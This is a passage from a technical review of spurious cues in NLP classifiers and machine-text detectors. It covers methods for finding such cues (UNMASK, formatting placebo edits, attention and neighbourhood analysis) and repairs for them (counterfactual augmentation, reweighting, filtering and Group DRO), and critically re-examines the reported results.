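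The second sample guards against chance patterns but not against patterns that run through the whole dataset, which are the ones UNMASK is meant to find. The choice of language model seems to matter little for finding candidates. When gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, replaced GPT-4o, the search proposed nine of the same ten cues.

### Removing a cue and keeping the label

To test a cue, GPT-4o rewrites examples that contain it, changing as little as possible. The rule that detects the cue must return false for the new version, and the correct label must stay the same. Qwen3-32B checks the label by classifying the rewritten pair without being given the original answer. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o receives feedback and rewrites the example again.

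For each accepted edit, UNMASK measures the change in the classifier's probability for the label y that goes with the cue:

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

Reliance on the cue makes Δp negative. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. They repeated the test on three training runs of each classifier, and the verdicts were the same every time. Six of the ten cues show the pattern:

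| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT (points) | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
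| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa immune to the three contradiction cues that only BERT relies on. The evidence is good for one of them, the combination of "there" and "no". In the run they report in detail, 78 edits that removed this combination had almost no effect on RoBERTa (t = −0.11). For the other two cues, the t-statistics were −1.67 and −1.38, from 75 and 47 edits, so a small effect remains possible.

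The cue in the last row of the table has the highest odds ratio, but it failed for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a classifier relies on the cue. That is true in general, but this cue is a poor example, because removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than removing the "there" and "no" combination did. It failed because only 27 different examples had usable edits. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at 34%, but that is for a 5% significance level. At the 1% level that UNMASK requires, the chance is about 15%, and raising it to 80% would take roughly 120 edits.

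The rules give another reason for doubt. A pair with "all" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis also counts as a case of opposite absolutes, unless the premise contains a negative word. The cue that BERT supposedly ignores is therefore nearly a special case of one that BERT was found to use, so BERT may still use it, though this is unconfirmed.

### How far the edits can be trusted

A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 accepted edits from MultiNLI and 50 from CivilComments, and judged that 94 of the 100 had kept the correct label. Five of the six failures were in MultiNLI, where the edits had slightly softened a sentence, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A good classifier should become less sure of a contradiction after such an edit. If 10% of the edits changed the label and the classifier's probability fell from 100% to zero each time, the average would drop by 10 points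 even if the classifier didn't rely on the cue. The actual drop from these edits is probably much smaller, because the changes in meaning were slight. But the confirmed effects in MultiNLI are only about 7 to 15 points, so even a small drop matters.

Rewriting may also lower a classifier's confidence by itself, because the edited pairs came from the training data and classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on than about new ones. Some of the edits had no effect on RoBERTa, which suggests that this drop is not always large. UNMASK does not control for it, for example by having GPT-4o rewrite the same examples without removing the cue and subtracting the resulting drop in probability from the drop measured when the cue is removed.

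Other flaws have the opposite effect. One original hypothesis is that no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because no one knows that style. In the edited version, temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation does not list "cannot", so the edit counts as removing the negation even though one remains. A classifier that relies on negation in general may hardly react to this edit.

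When a text contains several of the ten cues, GPT-4o removes them together, so part of the effect measured for one cue may come from another. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removed only one cue at a time. Nine of the ten toxicity cues still had a significant effect on BERT. The effect of the tenth, interjections, was not significant (p = 0.068), though removing interjections along with other cues had lowered the probability of toxicity by 24 points.

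### Why did sentiment words have no effect?

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on film reviews, where they expected it to confirm nothing. It selected groups of words strongly linked to a label, such as "bad" and "worst" or "superb" and "excellent". Thirteen of these groups occurred often enough to test, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2, which contains short film-review excerpts, and 0.7 points on IMDB, which contains full reviews.

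They explain that a classifier is not making a mistake when it responds to sentiment words, because those words are what the task measures. But the test shows only whether removing a word changes the prediction, not whether the word is legitimate evidence. Removing insults from CivilComments lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, even though insults are equally legitimate evidence of toxicity.

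A more likely reason for the null result is that the edit must preserve the sentiment. If GPT-4o deletes "terrible" from a hostile review, the remaining text must still be hostile, or GPT-4o must add other hostile wording. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so there is usually plenty of other evidence for the label, and the classifier's probability may be too close to 100% to move much. Suppose "terrible" adds 1 to the log-odds of a negative label. Removing it from a review with log-odds of 5 lowers the probability from 99.3% to 98.2%, a drop well below the 3-point threshold. Removing it from a review with log-odds of 1 would lower the probability from 73% to 50%.

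BERT probably uses words like "terrible", as one of Ravuru and Srivastava's own results suggests. When they erased the directions in BERT's activations that correspond to eight of the IMDB word groups, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The sentiment experiment used only BERT and a single training run. Reporting changes in log-odds, or editing only reviews that the classifier labels with low confidence, would make the test more sensitive.

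### The same search in preference data

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. To build a reward model, they usually collect answers to the same prompt and record which one people preferred. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery part of UNMASK to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They searched each of its six subsets separately for cues that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

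| Subset | Cue in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | An offer to help solve the problem step by step | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

None of the 95 candidate rules passed in the sixth subset, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. Either those answers have no such cues or the rules could not express them.

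The correlation between formatting and preference changed direction across subsets. Section headers were associated with preferred answers in the Factuality subset, while three or more bold passages were associated with rejected answers in the Focus subset. A reward model that learned to give higher scores to heavily formatted answers would do better on Factuality but worse on Focus.

Some of these cues are not spurious. The strongest link, with an odds ratio of 161, is between prompts about personal information and refusals, and refusing may be the right response. Ravuru and Srivastava write that UNMASK recovers known biases of reward models, but they did not test any reward model, so the results describe only the benchmark. Cues in the benchmark can differ from a model's biases. In Focus, long answers are usually the rejected ones, so a reward model biased towards length would do badly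 there.

### A formatting edit with a placebo

A program can edit formatting cues without changing any words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used this to test three public detectors of machine-written text, none of which had been trained on their ten collections of scientific documents. They first measured how human and machine documents in each collection differ in line length, double spacing, curly quotation marks and dashes. Their program then stripped the formatting from a machine-written document, applied the human pattern, and checked that the letters and digits were unchanged.

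A detector's output might change simply because the text was reformatted. The placebo edit is meant to measure this effect. The program strips the same document and imposes the machine pattern, so the text goes through the same processing but doesn't look any more human.

Let T be the set of machine documents that the detector originally labels correctly. Write h(x) for document x with human formatting, m(x) for x with machine formatting, and D for the detector's decision. The two shares of reversed decisions are

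R_H = (1/|T|) × (number of x in T with D(h(x)) = human)

R_M = (1/|T|) × (number of x in T with D(m(x)) = human)

The placebo-corrected Artifact Reliance Score is R_H − R_M, the share of correct decisions that human formatting reverses minus the share that the placebo reverses. If these shares are 30% and 25%, the score is only 0.05, and most of the reversals come from general instability.

The score has a weakness when a detector misses many machine documents. Those it does catch may be the ones whose formatting looks most machine-like, and human formatting changes them most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore also use a measure that covers all machine documents. Let s(x) be the detector's score for machine authorship, between 0 and 1. Human formatting lowers it by s(x) − s(h(x)) and the placebo by s(x) − s(m(x)). Subtracting the second from the first cancels s(x) and leaves

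s(m(x)) − s(h(x))

averaged over all machine documents. This measure needs no cut-off between "human" and "machine".

The detector released with HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers, reacted most. The last column of the table is the net share of reversals multiplied by the share of machine documents that the detector initially caught.

| Collection | Machine documents caught | Correct decisions reversed, net of placebo | Mean drop in score, net of placebo | Reversals as a share of all machine documents |
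|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, abstracts | 37% | 58% | 0.27 | 21% |
| SemEval-2024, abstracts | 32% | 45% | 0.20 | 14% |
| COLING-2025, abstracts | 44% | 42% | 0.21 | 19% |
| CHEAT, abstracts | 63% | −2% | −0.01 | −1% |
| IDMGSP, introductions | 48% | −34% | −0.17 | −16% |

The paper's abstract states that re-wrapping reverses 20–27% of a detector's correct decisions. In the body, however, that share is 42–58%, and 0.20 to 0.27 is the mean drop in score. Readers who know only the abstract will underestimate how often re-wrapping reverses a correct decision.

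The most convincing evidence comes from IDMGSP, where the line-break cue is reversed, so the machine pattern contains the cue that the HC3 detector associates with human authorship. The placebo, which uses this machine pattern, reversed 41.8% of correct decisions, compared with 7.9% for the human pattern. Neither general instability nor the selection of documents could produce this difference, and selection would be expected to raise the score. In CHEAT, where the formatting of the two classes hardly differs, the effect was close to zero.

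OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text also gave lower scores on the arXiv abstracts, but the mean drop was smaller, at 0.12 to 0.14. RADAR, which its developers trained against a program that paraphrases text to avoid detection, showed no mean change in score, although 5–18% of its correct decisions reversed. A tiny change in score can reverse the decision on a document close to a detector's cut-off, which is a good reason to report both the mean change in score and the share of decisions that reverse.

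The detectors relied on wrapped lines as a sign of human authorship, but not on unbroken text as a sign of machine authorship. When human documents that they had labelled correctly were given machine formatting, the detectors reversed at most 2% of their decisions.

Like Gao and colleagues' StyloCheck, this test needs only the detector's outputs, but it works for far fewer cues. For example, it can't test average word length, which separates human from machine abstracts in CHEAT and GPABench2, because no program can change average word length without changing the words.

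### Can the dataset predict the reliance?

Running a surface probe on a dataset takes less work than testing every detector. Across the ten collections, the rank correlation between the probe's macro-F1 and the HC3 detector's reliance score was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for a probe that used only the four formatting features.

This ranking of the two probes depends on how one counts IDMGSP. Its reliance score is negative, so it ranks as the collection with the least reliance, although the detector reacted strongly to its formatting. If the collections are ranked by the absolute value of the score, the correlation falls to 0.84 for the full probe and rises to 0.94 for the formatting features. Formatting features are then the better predictor, as one would expect for a test that changes only formatting. The evidence is also weaker because six of the ten collections belong to one family.

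Neither the probe nor the reliance score predicted which collections would produce detectors that fail elsewhere. Their correlations with the loss on other collections were −0.16 and −0.33, both far from significant. This may be partly because Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured reliance in a ready-made detector but transfer failure in detectors they trained themselves. Applying the formatting edits to those trained detectors would show whether the ones that rely most on line breaks also lose the most on other collections.

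### Which words does the model attend to?

Editing tests can only check a cue that someone already suspects. Other methods look inside the model for words that have an unusually large influence. Wang and colleagues start with attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on some words more than others. BERT adds a marker at the start of each text and bases its classification on the activations at that marker. Their method records the attention from the marker to each word in the last layer, multiplies it by the probability of the predicted label, and averages the result over a dataset.

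Rare words can get high averages by accident, so the method takes the logarithm of each word's share of the total and subtracts a penalty of

λ / log(1 + c)

where c is the number of times the word occurs. With λ = 8 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 11.5 for a word that occurs once and 1.7 for one that occurs 100 times. The choice of λ is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to it, but raising λ from 4 to 10 replaced 22 of the 50 top-ranked words.

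The method then keeps words that rank much higher on one dataset than on another, and replaces each with synonyms. If accuracy barely changes, it discards the word as genuine. In one case, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" turned a positive prediction for a review of a remote control into a negative one. Three annotators judged for each word whether it determines the sentiment of the sentences it appears in. These are the shares of the 50 top-ranked words that they considered spurious:

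| Dataset | Attention alone | After comparison with a second dataset | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The annotators judged the words rather than the model, so even 100% does not mean that BERT relies on all of them. The kitchen list consists largely of words like "utensils" and brand names like "Pyrex". When Wang and colleagues masked the spurious words in the kitchen test reviews that contained them, accuracy went from 99.15% to 99.21%. This does not suggest heavy reliance, though the model's confidence may have changed more than its accuracy.

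Synonym swaps can also mislead. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a review about keeping bread fresh produced an ungrammatical sentence, and the classifier may have reacted to the odd phrasing. If a classifier treats the names of all famous directors as praise, replacing one with another won't change its prediction, so the swap won't reveal the reliance. The method also works mostly with single words, so it would not detect reliance on length or line breaks.

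A better check uses a dataset in which the cues are known. Wang and colleagues used a set of surgeons' and physicians' biographies. Earlier researchers had removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the set so that gender predicted occupation, and had listed twelve gendered words. The method ranked nine of those twelve words in its top 50, and six of its top ten words were on the list.

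In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) did this kind of check systematically. They planted word cues in text datasets and tested whether salience methods, which score the words of an input by their importance to a prediction, ranked the planted words highest. Some popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple cues, while one method often considered too simple worked very well for BERT. A developer should therefore test a method on a planted cue in their own model before relying on its scores. A method that finds a planted word may still miss a cue such as tone.

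### How a word's neighbours change

Training on a spurious cue can also change how a model represents the cue word. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) selected Amazon reviews so that every review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. RoBERTa fine-tuned on these reviews was right on only 53.3% of ordinary reviews that contained either word, compared with 95.6% for a model trained on an unselected sample.

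To see how fine-tuning had changed the model's representations of the words, Chew and colleagues fed each word to the model by itself and found its neighbours, the words with the most similar activations. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", while those of "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable". In a real set of comments, "Canada" occurred mostly in toxic ones, and its neighbours changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to "hypocrisy" and "idiots".

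They turn this into a score by comparing a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning:

(1/100) × Σ |g(neighbour i before) − g(neighbour i after)|

Here g is the probability that a reference model trained on the unselected sample assigns to the positive label. "Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points when the classifier was trained on the selected reviews and 0.09 when it was trained on the unselected ones. "Film", which was not tied to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases.

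The method needs no second dataset, but on ordinary data nobody has an unbiased reference model, so Chew and colleagues use the suspect model itself as the reference. On SST-2, annotators agreed that 53% of the 50 highest-scoring words were spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. But the words they agreed were spurious include "not", which a sentiment classifier needs to classify "not good" correctly. Annotators' agreement with a score is therefore weak evidence that the model is making a mistake.

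The score can also miss reliance altogether. In one version of the experiment, Chew and colleagues froze RoBERTa and trained only the final layer, which turns its activations into a label. The words' neighbours could not change, so every word scored zero. Yet the final layer had learned to use RoBERTa's existing representations of "book" and "movie" as cues. The classifier was right on 89.5% of test reviews selected like the training data, but on only 77.3% of ordinary reviews containing either word.

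## Does repairing the training data remove the reliance?

When a test shows that a classifier relies on a spurious cue, the developer can change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label, then retrain the classifier. This works best when a program can erase the cue completely. It works less well for cues made of words, because changing how one word correlates with the labels also changes how other words and phrases correlate with them.

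### Erasing the formatting

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tried the simplest repair on their collections of scientific documents. They replaced every line break and run of spaces with a single space, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. They then trained RoBERTa on each collection and tested it on the other nine, leaving out test documents that nearly duplicated a training document.

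| Test of RoBERTa (macro-F1) | Original formatting | Normalised formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts from the same collection, average of ten | 0.981 | 0.907 |
| Texts from other collections, average of all transfers | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Trained on arXiv abstracts, tested on four collections without formatting cues | 0.333 | 0.652 |

Nearly all the drop in the first row comes from the three arXiv collections, where scores fell by an average of 0.225 because RoBERTa could no longer use the line breaks. A developer who looked only at this row would reject the repair.

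The second row understates the benefit. The twelve transfers from arXiv abstracts to clean collections gained 0.319 on average, which alone would raise the average of all 90 transfers by 0.043. The observed rise was only 0.030, so the other transfers must have lost a little on average. The losses most likely came from transfers between arXiv collections, where the shared line-break cue had helped.

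DeBERTa has no access to line breaks or repeated spaces, and its averages changed by at most 0.002. These two cues, rather than the quotation marks or dashes, therefore probably account for RoBERTa's gains.

Erasing a cue does not guarantee that the classifier learns something better. After normalisation, RoBERTa scored about 0.74 on the clean collections when trained on the COLING-2025 abstracts, but only 0.53 when trained on those from M4. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

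The repair also works only for cues that can be edited without changing the words, which rules out cues such as average word length. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) reports the same limit in detectors of machine-written Kazakh. Before normalisation, 41.7% of outputs from the model gpt-oss-120b contained a non-breaking hyphen, while almost no human passages did. A program could remove those hyphens. But 86% of the human test passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of the machine ones, and a program cannot delete or insert numbers without changing the content. Even on normalised text, a logistic regression on 23 surface statistics reached an AUROC of 0.979.

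### Matching lengths across the labels

Length was another cue in the Kazakh data. Ozaman had asked the models for 150, 200 or 250 words, close to the human median of 175, but every model wrote less than requested. As a result, 18.5% of the machine texts had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. In a set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, 97% of those under 120 words would be machine-written.

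A detector based on mDeBERTa, a multilingual version of DeBERTa, wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when they were cut to their first 50 words. After Ozaman added training texts from two models whose outputs are especially short, the error rate on the 50-word passages rose to 82.2%.

To weaken the cue, Ozaman cut half of the human training passages to lengths drawn from the machine texts. This alone would bring the share of human texts under 120 words to roughly 9.5%, so a short text would be machine-written about 66% of the time instead of 97%. Ozaman also cut 15% of the texts in both classes to between 40 and 120 words. False alarms on 50-word texts fell from 26.9% to 13.2%. (The starting figure is higher here because this version of the detector had also trained on texts in the Latin alphabet.)

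These figures use the default cut-off of 0.5. A developer can instead choose the cut-off that flags 1% of a separate sample of human texts, and can choose a different one for short texts:

| Training lengths | Cut-off | Human 50-word texts flagged | Machine 50-word texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | Same for all lengths | 5.6% | 95.7% |
| Matched | Same for all lengths | 3.6% | 94.2% |
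| Unmatched | Separate for short texts | 1.5% | 79.4% |
| Matched | Separate for short texts | 1.3% | 67.3% |

Separate cut-offs reduced false alarms more than matching did, as Ozaman acknowledges. With separate cut-offs in place, matching made the detector worse on balance. It caught 12 percentage points fewer machine texts, while the difference between false-alarm rates of 1.5% and 1.3% was only one of the 394 short human texts in the test. However, the detector's score still depends on length. Separate cut-offs only compensate for this, and the developer has to measure a suitable one for each range of lengths.

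Matching may also increase false alarms on longer texts. For full-length passages, they rose from 0.8% to 1.9% on the test set but only from 1.3% to 1.5% on the development set, so much of the test-set rise may be chance. The short test texts are the openings of longer passages, and the matched training data contains similar cuts, so the detector may have learned that a cut-off passage can be human. That would not help it with texts that people wrote to be short.

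### How far should balancing go?

A developer loses little by making one property, length, uninformative about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky object to a much broader repair, balancing every word and phrase, because they say it removes useful defaults.

They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as a link between a profession and a gender, because developers often want a model to have no default assumption about these. They also accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation. Their objection therefore hardly applies to matching the length of human and machine texts or balancing the names of film directors. It applies more to balancing words such as "excellent", whose usual meaning is good evidence in most contexts.

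As an alternative to repairing the training data, Schwartz and Stanovsky propose letting a classifier abstain when the text does not settle the label. They gave RoBERTa a sentence in which the writer is greatly surprised that a film differed from what they expected. The sentence does not say whether the surprise was pleasant, but RoBERTa labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that the words "great" and "surprise" were responsible. They suggest that a model that can abstain might learn to rely less on such words, but they did not test this.

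### Rewriting texts so that the label changes

Another repair adds new texts instead of adjusting old ones. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had crowdworkers make the smallest changes that would turn a positive film review into a negative one, or the reverse. The original and the edited version both go into the training data, with opposite labels. Words the workers left unchanged, such as a director's name, appear once with each label and so stop predicting the label.

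To avoid the cost of human editing, Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated the procedure:

1. Fit an ordinary classifier and list the words with large weights.
2. For each word, look for a text with the opposite label that has nearly the same context but a different listed word, as in "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book".
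3. Keep the word if the similarity of the two contexts, measured with BERT, is above 0.95.
4. Replace the kept words in each training text with antonyms from a dictionary, and flip the label.

The third step kept 32 words for film reviews, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them determine the sentiment.

In one example, a reviewer writes that a free book sounded boring. "Free" was common in negative reviews of Kindle books, so the original classifier gave it a weight of −1.41. In the edited copy, the free book sounded interesting and the label is positive. After training on both the original reviews and edited copies like this one, the classifier gave "free" a weight of −0.92. The weight did not reach zero, probably because the program can only edit reviews that contain a word on its list. Suppose "free" occurs in 80 negative and 20 positive reviews. If the program can edit all of them,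 the combined data has 100 of each. If it can edit only half of each group, the combined data has 90 negative and 60 positive reviews, so "free" is still more common in negative reviews.

Wang and Culotta tested a word-count classifier on ordinary reviews and on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment:

| Training data | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, edited | Kindle reviews, ordinary | Kindle reviews, edited |
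|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Plus swaps of automatically chosen words | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Plus swaps of words listed by people | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Plus human edits | 81.8% | 86.9% | – | – |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 12 to 25 percentage points on edited reviews. Those gains match the version in which people listed 264 to 285 words to swap for each dataset. The fully automatic version gained 13 points on film reviews, 11 on Kindle reviews and 5.5 on single sentences from film reviews. Listing fewer than 300 words still takes much less work than rewriting 1,707 reviews, and performance levelled off after about 100 words.

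The swaps also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, by almost 14 points in one case. Wang and Culotta attribute this to the classifier losing spurious cues that still work in ordinary test data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because human edits should weaken the same cues, yet they did not lower accuracy on film reviews. Faulty swaps probably contributed. In an example from *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), the program changed "unfortunately" to "luckily" in a favourable remark about a film with a sad ending. The remark remained favourable, but the procedure would label the new version negative. In another, a sentence about a film that tried to show that racism is bad became one about showing that racism is "best".

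The edited test reviews are a demanding test of reversal because every cue the editor left alone now appears with the opposite label. But they come from the same domain as the training reviews, and the training and test edits change the same kinds of words, so the gains may not carry over to texts that differ in other ways.

### Evidence that the editors never touched

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how this repair can go wrong. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis states that two children are eating something. An editor makes the hypothesis a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, as a spurious cue would. If all the edits change verbs, the classifier learns to ignore numbers, and it fails when another hypothesis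 mentions three children. Joshi and He prove that, for a simple linear model, editing too little of the genuine evidence can make the classifier perform worse than no editing.

To test this on real data, they sorted crowdworkers' edits of SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit:

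| Training data | Single-word replacement | Insertion | Change of number or quantity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Single-word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on single-word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit by about 4 points but lowered it on the other types in the table, in one case by 14 points. Results for some of these classifiers varied by up to 5 points between training runs, so the smaller losses are uncertain.

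The pattern was different on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where adding single-word replacements to the training data improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, by 2 to 12 points. Training on one type of edit can therefore improve accuracy on others, but not reliably. Using a wider variety of edits in the SNLI training set, with its size held fixed, gave better accuracy on MultiNLI.

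Joshi and He also found that the crowdsourced edits of SNLI strengthened two of the cues described earlier, word overlap and negation. Editors have habits, just as the original crowdworkers did, and inserting "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Edits written by a language model could show similar patterns. Traces of rewriting that appear in every edited text should do less harm, because changing labels in both directions spreads those traces evenly over the labels.

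Even when edited data helps, additional unedited data may work at least as well. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited pairs improved generalisation only as much as the same number of newly written pairs, and could make a model less robust to challenge examples. According to the paper, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes a crowdworker as long as a new example. The paper still recommends edits for testing, where experts can design them to expose a particular weakness.

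### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Reweighting changes no text and adds none. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, used it to ask whether a model keeps a bias after the data has lost it. They gave each training example i a weight qᵢ, chosen so that for every word w and every label y, as nearly as possible,

(total weight of examples with w and y) / (total weight of examples with w) = 1 / (number of labels)

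During training, they multiplied each example's loss by its weight. They did this for every word that occurred at least 100 times (3,866 words in SNLI). The average distance from perfect balance fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI, from 0.154 to 0.047 in Quora Question Pairs, and from 0.042 to 0.012 in QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. It rose from 0.022 to 0.084 in MultiNLI, which started with little imbalance, so they left that dataset out of the next step.

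To test the trained models, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly linked to each label. They divided the test examples that contain these words into those with the word's usual label and those with another label. A model that has not learned the links should be about equally accurate on both. The p-value is the chance that the usual-label examples would do at least as well as observed if the model's errors fell at random. The table gives p-values for RoBERTa, with three training runs each, and for a smaller network, an LSTM, without any pretraining:

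| Dataset | RoBERTa, original data | RoBERTa, reweighted data | LSTM, original data | LSTM, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.006 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Quora Question Pairs | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

Only RoBERTa on QNLI showed no sign of bias after reweighting, and its bias had been weak beforehand. Pretraining cannot be the only source of the remaining bias, because the LSTM was still biased and had not been pretrained.

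A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, not its size, so a small gap can be highly significant if the test set is large. The gap may also have a cause other than reliance. Examples with an unusual label may be harder, and Serrano and colleagues suggest that some are of lower quality. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely show what anyone's favorite thing is, so most hypotheses containing "favorite" are neutral, and the exceptions may be strange or mislabelled. The results show that reweighting did not make the models equally accurate on the two groups, but they don't show how much the models still relied on the words.

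One reason for the failure is that reweighting cannot add new examples. In SNLI, 2,368 training pairs that contain "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. Balancing the three labels for this word alone would require giving those 13 pairs, on average, 364 times the weight of a contradiction pair. A large model can memorise 13 pairs without learning when "nobody" is compatible with entailment.

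Such heavy weights can also create new cues, since any phrase in one of the 13 pairs becomes strongly linked to that pair's label. Serrano and colleagues measured 200 random two-word phrases in each dataset and found that their average distance from balance rose from 0.059 to 0.122 in SNLI, from 0.134 to 0.173 in QNLI and from 0.215 to 0.224 in Quora Question Pairs. They suggest that models recover the bias of single words from these phrases. The results only partly fit this explanation, because RoBERTa's bias disappeared in QNLI, where the phrases became clearly less balanced, but remained in the Quora data, where they hardly changed.

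### Filtering out the easy examples

A dataset builder can also remove examples that a cue makes easy, without having to identify the cue. In adversarial filtering, the builder trains a model and discards the examples it solves easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. Two tests of common sense, SWAG and HellaSWAG, were built this way. The first models scored 59% on SWAG and 47% on HellaSWAG, and later ones reached 86% and 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky believe that the larger models learned subtler cues that the filter had missed. The scores alone cannot establish this, because better understanding of the texts would also raise them.

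Filtering with a stronger model removes subtler cues, but it also removes more of what a classifier should learn. Partial filtering can reverse a cue, as with the word "no" in SNLI. Developers should therefore recalculate the z-statistics after filtering a dataset and check their signs as well as their size.

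## Which training methods reduce the reliance, and at what cost?

Developers who can't remove a cue from the texts automatically can change the training procedure instead. The methods differ mainly in what the developer must know about the cue.

| Method | What the developer must supply | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The cue's value in every training example | Minimises the loss of the worst group |
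| Just Train Twice (JTT) | No group labels for the training data | Repeats the examples that a first model gets wrong |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | A set of examples with groups of equal size | Retrains only the last layer |
| Product of experts | A second model that sees only the cue | Teaches the main model what the cue does not explain |
| LEACE | Examples with and without the cue | Erases the cue's direction from the activations |
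| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Data from several sources in which the cue's strength differs | Penalises a classifier that suits some sources better than others |

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss of standard training with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the examples i in group g

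Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and n_g is the number of examples in group g. When a cue reverses, the small groups become large ones, so a low worst-group loss also limits the damage.

In the worked example with 90% agreement, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the length rule and 80% for the signal rule. Group DRO therefore produces the signal rule, which is 10 percentage points less accurate than the length rule on the training data.

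A large model can avoid this choice by memorising training examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI, with the examples divided into six groups by label and by whether they contained a negation word. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

| Training | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | Average, test data |
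|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the model fits the data | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, until the model fits the data | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Standard, stopped early | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

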